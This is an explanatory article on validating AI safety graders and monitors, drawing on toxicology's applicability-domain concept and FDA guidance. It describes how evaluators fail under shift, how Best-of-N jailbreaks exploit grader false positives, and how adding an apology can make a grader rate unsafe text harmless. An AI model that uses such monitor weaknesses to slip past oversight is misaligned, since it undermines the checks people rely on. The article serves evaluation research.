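# Applicability domains for automated AI safety evaluators

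## What an applicability domain is and why safety evaluators need one

An applicability domain is the range of cases in which a model makes predictions with a stated reliability. The term comes from toxicology, where regulators accept some computer predictions in place of laboratory tests and need to know which chemicals a given model can assess reliably. AI developers have a similar problem because they now use AI models to assess the safety of other AI systems, which human raters used to do, and each evaluator is more reliable on some material than on others.

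One widely used grader illustrates this. A grader is an evaluator that scores outputs during testing, often called an "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models comply with harmful requests. To score the answers, the team fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, and checked it on a set that people had labelled by hand. An answer counted as harmful if the model did what the request asked or clearly tried to, so a script for recording someone's keystrokes counted even if it had a bug. The new grader beat every existing one on that set.

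Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, then ran this grader and eight other evaluators on answers from ten models. They reported F1, a score out of 100 that falls when an evaluator misses unsafe answers or raises false alarms. The HarmBench grader scored 100.0 on answers from Qwen but 70.6 on answers from Llama 2. A team that had checked the grader only on Qwen's answers would have found no errors and had no warning of the lower score on Llama 2's.

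The exact gap deserves little weight, since a perfect score probably means a small sample. The pattern across evaluators is stronger evidence. Llama 2's answers produced the lowest score for at least seven of the nine evaluators, and Llama Guard, Meta's own safety classifier, scored 74.6 on answers from the model Koala but only 44.4 on those from Llama 2.

These models are old, but the problem persists. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) tested four graders on answers to adversarial prompts. Human raters had judged half of the answers harmful, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. With plain harmful requests, the HarmBench grader's accuracy was as low as 45% on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and reached 58% on answers from a larger Gemma model. Accuracy would be higher on a full set of test outputs, because the human raters saw only answers that another grader had flagged, which left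 out the obvious refusals that any grader gets right.

### What graders and monitors replace

A grader receives a request and a stored answer and returns a label or a score. A monitor runs while people use the system and flags conversations or actions. Many monitors are guard models, which are classifiers that detect unsafe content. Liu and colleagues describe the usual design, in which the guard model labels the user's message or the system's answer safe or unsafe, then assigns unsafe content a category from a fixed list. Without evaluators, people would have to read the same text and compare it with a written policy.

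Human grading is slow and expensive, and testing now produces too many answers for people to grade. One attack that Schwinn and colleagues studied, Best-of-N, sends many slightly garbled copies of a request and keeps the answer that a grader scores as most harmful. In their runs, it made up to 10,000 attempts per request. Their human-labelled dataset contained 6,642 answers, fewer than this attack can produce from a single request. They labelled 2,370 of those answers themselves, and outside labellers, who first had to pass a ten-example quiz, labelled the other 4,272.

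These human verdicts are reference labels, the results against which people check an evaluator. In toxicology, the reference results come from experiments. When human labour is scarce, models may produce the reference labels, which can blur the distinction between evaluator and reference. For *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) needed labels for 37,660 answers to Chinese-language prompts, so they had several models produce the labels and three safety experts audit samples of them.

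In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) attribute the popularity of graders to their low cost, scale and good agreement with human judgement. They also think graders have made evaluation too easy, because a researcher can now run an evaluation without specifying who the results are for or what setting they apply to. They propose a checklist of 45 questions, including whether the user has validated borrowed criteria in the new context.

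### The Ames test and a model that predicts it

Toxicologists began replacing experiments with predictions decades ago. The Ames test is a quick bacterial test for mutagens, chemicals that cause changes in DNA. A laboratory takes bacteria with a defect that stops them making histidine, an amino acid they need to grow, and spreads them on a plate with very little of it. A few bacteria regain the ability to make histidine through chance mutations and form colonies. If many more colonies appear when the laboratory adds a chemical, the chemical counts as a mutagen in this test. The laboratory normally uses several strains of bacteria and runs the test with and without an extract of liver enzymes, because some chemicals become mutagenic only after the body has processed them.

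A quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts a chemical's property from its structure, on the premise that similar structures behave similarly. To predict an Ames test result, the user enters the structure, often as a line of text, and the model returns "positive" or "negative". Some models apply rules written by experts, such as one that treats aromatic amines as an alert because they often cause mutations. Others fit a statistical relationship between structural features and past test results. The international guideline on mutagenic impurities in medicines requires one model of each type.

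In toxicology, a model's endpoint is the property it is meant to predict. This model's endpoint is the result of an Ames test under specified conditions. A model can predict that result very well without establishing whether the chemical causes cancer in people, which is a broader question.

### The definition of the domain

The standard definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose work includes setting common rules for testing chemicals. Its *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2007) defines the applicability domain as the "response and chemical structure space" in which a model "makes predictions with a given reliability". The response is the effect the model predicts. Structure covers the chemical groups in a molecule and physical properties such as its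 weight.

The phrase "a given reliability" means that a model has no single domain until someone decides how many errors are tolerable. Tolerating fewer errors gives the same model a smaller domain and leaves more chemicals without a prediction.

OECD illustrates the idea with a family of alcohols. Suppose a toxicologist has measured the narcotic effects of ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol, which have two, three, four, six and seven carbon atoms, and has fitted a straight line relating the effect to molecular weight. Pentanol, with five carbon atoms, is inside the domain. Methanol, with one, and octanol, with eight, are outside it. They belong to the same family, but their weights lie beyond the measured range, so any prediction for them is an extrapolation. It may turn out to be right. The toxicologist just has no evidence that it will. (Ranges like this are the simplest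 way to draw the boundary, and there are many others.)

A chemical can also sit inside the measured ranges and still get a bad prediction. The OECD guidance gives the example of certain esters that are toxic to aquatic organisms. Ordinary esters act as simple narcotics, and adding a halogen atom, such as chlorine, to a plain hydrocarbon chain does not change how that chemical acts. But a halogen atom right next to the ester's carbonyl group makes the molecule reactive and sharply increases its toxicity. A check that looks only for unfamiliar fragments would accept this molecule, and a model fitted to the simple narcotics would underestimate its toxicity.

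The domain also depends on the endpoint, which is the effect being predicted. One model can cover both phenols and anilines if it predicts toxicity to aquatic organisms, but not if it predicts mutations, because anilines, which are aromatic amines, tend to cause them and phenols do not. Something similar is probably true of safety evaluators. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that subtle propaganda is much harder for a grader to detect than explicit violence, so evidence that a grader is reliable on one category should not count as evidence that it is reliable on the other.

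### Five principles for a model and four for a prediction

In November 2004 OECD member countries agreed on the information that should accompany a QSAR model when a regulator considers it. OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* are these:

1. A defined endpoint. Laboratories can measure a property by different protocols, so the developer has to identify the experimental system that the model imitates.
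2. An unambiguous algorithm. Other people need to be able to reproduce the predictions.
3. A defined applicability domain.
4. Suitable measures of performance. Goodness-of-fit and robustness concern performance on the data behind the model; predictivity requires a test on chemicals that played no part in building it.
5. A mechanistic interpretation, if possible. The developer considers why the structural features would produce the effect. OECD does not reject a model merely because nobody can explain it.

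Developers of safety graders usually report how well the grader agrees with human ratings on a fixed test set. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this agreement tends to be very high. Developers usually don't state where it holds, however. Results from a commercial grader can also be hard to reproduce, because its owner can change the model without warning. Mazeika and colleagues gave this risk as a reason for building an open grader.

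The 2004 principles apply to models, but regulators learned from experience that a valid model could still give an unacceptable prediction. OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore added four principles for individual predictions: the input should be correct, the substance within the applicability domain, the prediction reliable, and the outcome fit for the regulatory purpose.

An Ames model can satisfy all the 2004 principles and still give a misleading result for a new substance, for reasons that its average accuracy would not reveal. A company might enter the structure of the main ingredient and forget an impurity, although a mutagenic impurity can make the whole substance mutagenic. The substance might contain a chemical group that is absent from the training data. Or it might fall inside the model's stated domain, but in a region with few training chemicals, where the model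 has already made wrong predictions for closely related substances.

Fitness for purpose is a separate requirement, because a reasonable prediction can still be useless for the decision at hand. In an OECD example, a regulatory decision depends on whether a substance's solubility in water is above or below 0.10 milligrams per litre. The model predicts 0.09 with high uncertainty, so a regulator cannot base the decision on it. *Applicability domain*, an article on how to formalise the concept, similarly distinguishes confidence in the model, in the prediction and in the decision.

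The same division is useful for safety evaluators. A company choosing between two monitors can reasonably compare their average performance on a benchmark. But before suspending a user's account over one flag, the company needs to know whether the monitor is reliable on conversations like the one it flagged.

### Measuring an evaluator's errors

Some statistical terms are necessary for stating how reliable an evaluator is, and real figures make them easier to follow. Yang and colleagues tested seven evaluators on answers to adversarial Chinese prompts. For Llama Guard 4, a more recent guard model from Meta, they reported a recall of 43.11%, a false positive rate of 8.14% and a precision of 57.11%. Together these figures imply that about a fifth of the answers were unsafe. Scaled to 1,000 answers, the counts look like this:

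| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Truly unsafe | 86 | 114 | 200 |
| Truly safe | 65 | 735 | 800 |
| Total | 151 | 849 | 1,000 |

Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of truly unsafe cases that the evaluator flags (86 of 200, or 43%). The false positive rate is the share of truly safe cases that it flags (65 of 800, or 8%), and specificity is one minus this rate. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly unsafe (86 of 151, or 57%). The base rate is the share of all cases that are unsafe, which is 20% in this table. Accuracy is 82%, only slightly above the 80% that an evaluator would get by never flagging anything.

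Precision depends on the base rate. If *r* is recall, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the base rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

Yang and colleagues found that only 0.93% to 3.35% of answers to ordinary prompts, without adversarial rewording, were unsafe, depending on the model. Suppose the base rate is 2% and the same evaluator's recall and false positive rate are unchanged. Of 1,000 answers, 20 would be unsafe. The evaluator would flag about 9 of them, along with about 80 safe answers, so precision would drop from 57% to 10%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, would drop from 49 to 16.

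In the HarmBench tests, the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 had the lowest average rates of successful attack, so Llama 2's answers in the later comparison probably included fewer unsafe ones. That would lower F1 even if the graders judged its answers as well as they judged other models' answers. This effect may explain some of the drop from 100.0 to 70.6, but we can't tell how much from F1 alone. Either way, the score on Qwen's answers was a poor predictor of the score on Llama 2's.

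Precision can get very low in adversarial testing. Of the 6,642 answers that the StrongREJECT grader had flagged for Schwinn and colleagues, human raters found only 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round, but its description of the ratings fits the counts.)

Many evaluators return a score, and the user flags cases that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On attacked outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, the grader JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, so a better threshold would not have helped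 much.

Calibration concerns an evaluator's confidence. If an evaluator is well calibrated, then 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Liu and colleagues measured departures from this with the expected calibration error. They sorted *N* verdicts into bins *B* by confidence, took the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averaged the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

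$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

An evaluator can classify well and still be badly calibrated. On adversarial prompts, the guard model WildGuard had the highest F1 of the models tested, 92.8, but a calibration error of 34.9%.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers used to build or validate a model and the cases it is later applied to. Schwinn and colleagues distinguish model shift (another system wrote the answers), attack shift (an adversarial prompt has distorted them) and data shift (the subject matter differs). A change in the base rate is also a distribution shift.

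Many statistical guarantees hold only if there is no such shift. They usually assume exchangeability, which means that new cases arise in the same way as the calibration cases, so every ordering of old and new cases is equally likely. Suppose a company records a monitor's scores on 99 safe conversations and sets the alarm to go off only above the highest score. If the next safe conversation is exchangeable with those 99, each of the 100 is equally likely to have the top score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 100. The company does not need to know how the monitor works. But if it replaces the system behind the conversations with one that writes differently, the calculation no longer applies.

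Unlike a chemical, an AI system may change in response to the model that assesses it, because developers can train it on the evaluator's scores or use those scores to select among its versions and outputs.

Best-of-N shows how selection alone can mislead. Suppose a grader has a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, and the attack collects 10,000 harmless answers to a request. The grader will flag about ten, and a tester who counts any flag as a success will record a successful attack. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks they tried, but the lowest after they corrected the rates for the grader's precision.

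## Stating what the evaluator must measure and what decision rests on it

OECD's first principle is a defined endpoint, and "harmful" is too vague to be one. When a grader labels an answer harmful, the label could refer to at least three different properties:

| Endpoint | Question | Source of the reference label |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Did the model try to supply what a harmful request asked for? | A trained reader with a written policy |
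| Usability | Would the answer work if someone followed it? | A known correct answer, an expert or a practical test |
| Added risk | Does access to the model make real harm more likely? | A comparison of people with and without the model |

The HarmBench grader measures compliance, since it counts the keystroke script even if the script has a bug. The same script would fail a measure of usability. A script that does run may still add no risk, because anyone can find a better one online. Conversely, a model might refuse every openly harmful request and still add risk by giving good answers to a series of innocent-looking questions.

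The right endpoint depends on what the team wants to know. To check whether safety training worked, the team should measure compliance. A model that tries to help someone build a bomb has failed that test even if its instructions are nonsense. Nonsense instructions shouldn't count if the team wants to know how dangerous the model would be when used by someone who intends harm, so the team shouldn't report compliance as a measure of danger.

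### Harmful-sounding answers and usable answers

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Mei and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, reported that many apparent jailbreaks are hallucinations, answers that sound harmful but are false or don't work. They proposed checking factual accuracy and functionality separately from toxicity.

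In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) later tested both the models that write such answers and the graders that score them. To test the models, they wrote quiz questions from technical manuals and underground forums about drugs, weapons and financial fraud. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models answered about 65% of the true-or-false questions correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The team asked each multiple-choice question three times, with the options in a different order each time. The models were right all three times on about half the questions and at least once on 82% to 84%. The team took the higher figure as a sign of latent knowledge, but random guessing among the four options would be right at least once on 58%.

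In contrast, the team reports that published jailbreaks can get models to answer nearly every request in AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, as graded by GPT-4. The comparison is loose because the jailbreaks and the quiz involved different models, and newer models probably know more.

The experiment on graders is more direct. The team wrote 50 harmful question-and-answer pairs by hand, then replaced more and more of the real information in the answers with fabrications. They kept the malicious text at the beginning and end of each answer. They then tried 20 graders, made by combining five published grading prompts with four models. When none of the real information was left, 13 of the 20 graders still flagged at least 82% of the answers. One prompt produced rates of 98% to 100% with every model, while another ranged from 0% with a Qwen model to 60% with GPT-4o. (A rate of 0% isn't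 necessarily good, since a grader that never flags anything would get it too.)

Yan and colleagues call these flags false positives, which is correct only if the endpoint is usability. A model that responds to a request for bomb instructions by confidently making them up has still complied, and a compliance grader should flag it. So nobody can calculate a grader's false positive rate before choosing an endpoint.

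Usability is hard to label because few people can judge whether bomb instructions would work, and nobody should test them. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to refuse questions on harmless subjects with known answers, such as mathematics. All eight jailbreaks they tried got past the refusals on mathematics, but the models' accuracy fell by up to 92%. This method gives objective reference labels for usability. It assumes that a jailbreak spoils dangerous answers about as much as it spoils harmless ones, which seems plausible but is difficult to verify.

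Yan and colleagues similarly replaced harmful tasks with harmless ones of the same structure to study planning. The models' plans scored about 0.85 out of 1 for completeness, but another language model gave those scores, so this result also depends on a grader.

### Whether a grader follows the stated definition

The vagueness of "harmful" is an example of a broader problem. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) criticise graders on the basis of measurement theory, which social scientists developed to turn abstract concepts into scores. A researcher starts with a broad concept such as safety, defines it precisely, designs a scoring procedure and obtains scores. The scores are reliable if repeating the procedure gives similar results, and valid if they reflect the definition. A grader can be perfectly reliable without being valid.

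Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human ratings researchers check graders against may not be valid, because instructions to raters are often vague and differ between studies. They found a clear case in SummEval, a benchmark for text summaries. Its creators gave raters a definition of "fluency" and a scale from 1 to 5. Of three later papers that used graders on this benchmark, one kept the definition, one used its own and one gave none. The three papers used scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100. A correlation between the grader's scores and the original ratings is therefore weak evidence of what either measured.

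A second objection is that a grader's score can track something other than the concept it is meant to measure. In one experiment the paper describes, adding an apology to unsafe text could make a safety grader rate the text harmless. The grader had apparently learned to associate apologies with refusals.

Defining the endpoint narrowly addresses part of this critique. If the raters and the grader both have to decide whether an answer contains specific listed items, they are at least meant to measure the same thing. An apology isn't on the list, so it is easier to recognise as an irrelevant influence. Few evaluations have been this specific. In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and concluded that the studies' evaluation systems lacked criteria for individual cases, which had led to misleading claims about how well the attacks worked. Their own benchmark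 provides a guideline for each case.

Narrow criteria can miss answers that are dangerous in ways they don't list. Even a careful definition is useful only if the grader applies it. Narrow criteria also don't establish that the grader agrees with human raters, which needs a separate test.

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested how 13 graders label users' requests as safe or unsafe under different policies. Ten of the graders were general-purpose language models and three were trained specifically for safety. Human annotators had already recorded each request's safety category and severity, so the team could work out the correct labels under a new policy without collecting new ratings.

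The normal policy covered five categories, including self-harm, sexual content and misinformation, and generally allowed neutral information about them. One altered policy made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made every mention of the five categories unsafe, so asking where to find resources on self-harm broke the rules. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts. The graders changed about 5% on average, so they made at most about a third of the changes they should have. Their accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points.

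When the team removed the policy, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of its level with the normal policy. The graders had probably learned what counts as "unsafe" during training, and the normal policy happened to match what they had learned.

Two further experiments make it unlikely that the graders just couldn't follow a complicated instruction. In one, the policy said that only ball sports were unsafe, and most graders labelled everything correctly, although Anthropic's Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% of cases wrong when the text was unsafe in the ordinary sense. In the other, the team kept the altered policies but asked for class "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", without mentioning safety. The graders then changed more than twice as many verdicts.

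Explanations helped the graders more when they covered recent slang or events. The researchers collected 194 English requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, around when many of the graders' training data ended. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised F1 by an average of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Similar explanations gave no consistent benefit on the multilingual requests, probably because most of the graders could already interpret the regional terms. Irrelevant explanations did no noticeable harm.

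This is a serious problem for anyone using a grader under a policy it was not trained on, and ordinary validation can miss it. Suppose a company's policy differs from the normal one on 15% of cases, and the grader applies the normal policy perfectly but ignores the company's. It would score a respectable 85% overall while getting every disputed case wrong. The company should therefore write test cases on which the two policies disagree and report accuracy on those separately. It could also try neutral class names. Choosing the most accurate grader is not enough, because Alloula and colleagues found that accuracy under the normal policy did not predict how well a grader adapted to a new one. They also warn that a grader that adapts more readily is more vulnerable to incorrect information in its prompt.

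### When only an experiment can supply the reference label

A reader can label compliance from the text alone. Judging usability sometimes needs no expert either, because a tester can run code or compare a calculation with the known answer. But chemists can't reliably tell from a molecule's structure whether it causes mutations, which is why the Ames test uses bacteria. Similarly, an expert can spot known mistakes in a language model's laboratory instructions, but can't tell by reading them whether a beginner would manage to carry them out. Added risk is even harder to judge from the text, because it also depends on what the person could have done without the model. Only an experiment can provide the reference label when the result depends on how people or materials behave and no comparable results are available.

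Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran an experiment of this kind with Active Site, a research organisation. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some answers. The participants worked alone in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours. They had five tasks, three of which together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

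Benchmarks had suggested that the models would help a lot. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A separate study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), gave novices computer-based biology questions and coding problems. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a fourfold increase in the odds of a correct answer. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult laboratory questions, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277.

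Before the results of the laboratory trial came out, subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) estimated how many participants would complete all three tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The forecast for the second group was clearly too high, since 27% would have meant about 21 people instead of four. But the trial doesn't show that the models were useless. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' completion rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the ratio of 2.25 that the forecasters had expected. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

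Other results point to modest help. In cell culture, one of the three core tasks, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The language-model group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. When the team pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

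The benchmarks and the trial measured different outcomes, so their results can both be right. A benchmark question measures whether a model, or a person using one, can produce the correct answer. The laboratory tasks also required people to ask useful questions, notice wrong advice and work skilfully by hand. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues also found that the models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

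The trial may also understate what the models could do. METR's article points out that many participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well, and that other developers could need months to build tools that make a model more useful. The models are also well over a year old, so the results shouldn't reassure anyone about current models.

Even this trial didn't measure real harm. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a malicious person would have to obtain. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters about a much larger effect. They predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely.

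The trial is also hard to use for checking a grader, because its result describes a set of models and a group of users. It doesn't identify which of the participants' thousands of exchanges with the models made success more likely. A grader that scores single answers for "added risk" therefore has no reference labels to be checked against, and its developers would do better to have it measure compliance or usability. They could then use trials to test whether models that score higher on usability also help people more.

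Experiments like this are too slow to run for every new model. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and METR's article proposes running trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies use in between. Cost is less of an obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark.

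### How the decision sets the accuracy needed

An evaluator can be accurate enough for one decision and not for another. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a way to reason about this for AI models whose output supports decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of medicines. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) asks a company to begin with three steps:

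1. State the question of interest, which is the specific question or decision that the model will address.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's exact role and whether other evidence will also help answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk. This combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of getting the decision wrong.

The company then plans how to show that the model is credible for that use, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. The performance standard should be stricter when the model risk is higher.

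The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug in a clinical trial sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a model predicts which participants can safely go home after a dose. Nothing else informs the decision, so the model's influence is high. A mistake could leave someone untreated during the reaction, so the consequence is also high, and so is the model risk. In the second, a model checks images of vials for the right volume of an injectable drug. A wrong volume would also be serious, but the manufacturer independently measures a sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the model risk is medium.

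The guidance is non-binding and doesn't cover AI safety evaluators, so developers can only borrow its reasoning. It was still a draft in October 2026, according to *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a guide from the software company IntuitionLabs. In July, Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) reported that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. In November, the FDA (2026) still described a regulatory framework for AI as a key priority.

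A company could state its monitor's endpoint and context of use in a similar way: "The monitor predicts whether two trained reviewers, applying version 3 of our policy, would agree that the assistant tried to supply malware. We use it to select conversations for those reviewers to read. We never suspend an account based on its output alone."

The last sentence gives the monitor less influence over suspensions. But the monitor still has complete influence over the conversations it doesn't flag, because nobody reads them. In FDA's vial example, the manufacturer samples every batch, including those in which the model detects no problem. To get the same protection, the company would have to read some unflagged conversations.

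### Precision when bad transcripts are rare

Suppose the company runs its monitor on 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 are bad. The monitor has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, and both figures hold for these transcripts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,079 flagged transcripts, 80 are bad, so precision is about 7%. There are about 12.5 false alarms for every true one, so acting on every flag is worthwhile only if the benefit of acting on a bad transcript is more than 12.5 times the loss from acting on a safe one.

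This monitor is very useful for choosing which transcripts people should read. About one in every 13 or 14 flagged transcripts would be bad, compared with one in every 1,000 picked at random. Reading the flagged transcripts at five minutes each would take about 90 hours, while reading the full set would take more than 8,300. Each false alarm would take five minutes of a reviewer's time and cause some loss of privacy for the user.

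The monitor isn't good enough to suspend accounts automatically. If each transcript came from a different user, the company would suspend 999 innocent people to catch 80 guilty ones. To reach a precision of 90% with the same recall, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.009%, or roughly one false alarm in 11,000 safe transcripts. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, the company would have to test the monitor on about 34,000 safe transcripts without a single false alarm.

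The raw number of flags is also a poor measure of how common bad behaviour is. The monitor flags 1.08% of transcripts, more than ten times the true rate of 0.1%. If a new version of the assistant produced twice as many bad transcripts, the number of flags would rise only from 1,079 to 1,158. A slight change in writing style that raised the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1% would add about 100 flags, more than the 79 added by doubling the bad behaviour.

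Whether 20 missed transcripts are acceptable depends on what is in them. If they contain spam or insults, the company can probably tolerate missing them. If one could involve someone planning a mass-casualty attack, the company should lower the monitor's threshold and accept more false alarms. If a lower threshold gave a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, reviewers would have to read 5,090 transcripts to find 95 bad ones, and the monitor would still miss five.

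## Testing whether the evaluator can stand in for human raters

The calculations above took the monitor's recall and false positive rate as given. To measure them, the company needs a reference set, a sample of cases that people have labelled under the same policy the evaluator uses. It can also use this set to test whether the evaluator's labels are good enough to replace another human rater's.

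### Building the reference set

The test compares the evaluator with the raters' labels, so its result can't be more trustworthy than those labels. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) recommends using experts where possible and, at minimum, highly trained crowd-workers. Researchers who know the task well can label items themselves. The right expertise depends on the endpoint. Raters should work independently and not see the evaluator's verdict first, since it could sway them.

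Calderon and colleagues advise having at least three raters, because if only two disagree, nobody can tell which has the unusual view. They also find that 50 to 100 items are usually enough to decide whether a grader can replace a rater. Measuring recall takes more items, because only the unsafe ones count. If a reference set contains 20 unsafe items and the evaluator catches 16, its measured recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%.

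Frequent disagreement between raters can mean that the policy is unclear, that the raters are unsuited to the task or that the question is partly a matter of opinion. Rewriting the policy only fixes the first problem. Calderon and colleagues note that with hate speech, often only one rater, from an underrepresented group, recognises the offence, and a majority vote would discard that rater's label. It is therefore worth keeping every rater's label. The team should also keep the contested items. These are probably harder for the evaluator too, so dropping them would make the evaluator look better than it is.

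Raters who read only flagged transcripts can measure the monitor's precision but not its recall, so the sample has to include unflagged ones too. But a small random sample of those doesn't help much. If raters read 300 of the 98,921 unflagged transcripts and find nothing bad, up to 1% of them (989) could still be bad, and recall could be as low as about 7% instead of 80%. To rule out a recall below 50%, raters would have to read about 3,700 unflagged transcripts without finding a bad one.

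The company can do better by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as just below the monitor's threshold or among conversations that users have reported. It should still sample some transcripts with very low scores, because a kind of misuse that the monitor fails to detect may score that low. It also needs to record each transcript's chance of selection so that it can correct its totals for the monitor's errors.

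### Why raw agreement misleads

When unsafe cases are rare, an evaluator's rate of agreement with human raters has the same weakness as accuracy. The company's monitor would agree with perfect raters on 98,981 of the 100,000 transcripts, or 99.0%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would agree on 99.9%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

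Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed share of cases on which the two agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected by chance if each assigned labels at random but used "bad" as often as it actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The raters call 0.1% of the transcripts bad and the monitor flags 1.079%. By chance, both labels would be "bad" in 0.001% of cases and "safe" in 98.822%, so *p<sub>e</sub>* is 0.98823. Kappa is then (0.98981 − 0.98823) / (1 − 0.98823), or about 0.13.

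| | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
| The monitor, 0.1% of transcripts bad | 99.0% | 0.13 |
| A monitor that never flags, 0.1% bad | 99.9% | 0 |
| The monitor, 50% of transcripts bad | 89.5% | 0.79 |

Kappa ranks the two monitors correctly. But in the last row, the monitor has the same recall and false positive rate as in the first row, and kappa rises from 0.13 to 0.79 only because half of the transcripts are bad. A high kappa on a balanced test set therefore doesn't imply a high kappa in use, and a team should report recall and the false positive rate alongside kappa.

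Researchers haven't agreed on a kappa or F1 score at which an evaluator is good enough to replace a human rater. Human raters disagree with each other, so even a careful one wouldn't match the majority perfectly. A fairer standard is how well a human rater would do on the same items.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues turned this standard into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. It works as follows:

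1. **Leave one rater out.** Set aside the labels of one rater, *j*, and use the remaining raters as the reference.
2. **Compare the grader with that rater.** For each item, work out what share of the remaining raters gave the same label as the grader, and what share gave the same label as rater *j*. Whichever has the higher share wins the item, and a tie counts as a win for both. Call the grader's share of wins *ρ<sub>f</sub>* and the rater's *ρ<sub>h</sub>*.
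3. **Allow a margin for cost.** A grader is much cheaper than a person, so it may do slightly worse and still be the better choice. The suggested margin, *ε*, is 0.2 if the raters are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled (trained students, for instance) and 0.1 if they are crowd-workers.
4. **Test the comparison.** The grader beats rater *j* if *ρ<sub>f</sub>* is significantly greater than *ρ<sub>h</sub>* − *ε*.
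5. **Repeat for every rater.** Several tests give several chances of a lucky result, so apply a correction, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which makes the threshold for significance stricter.
6. **Calculate the winning rate.** This is the share of raters that the grader beats. The grader passes if it is at least 0.5.

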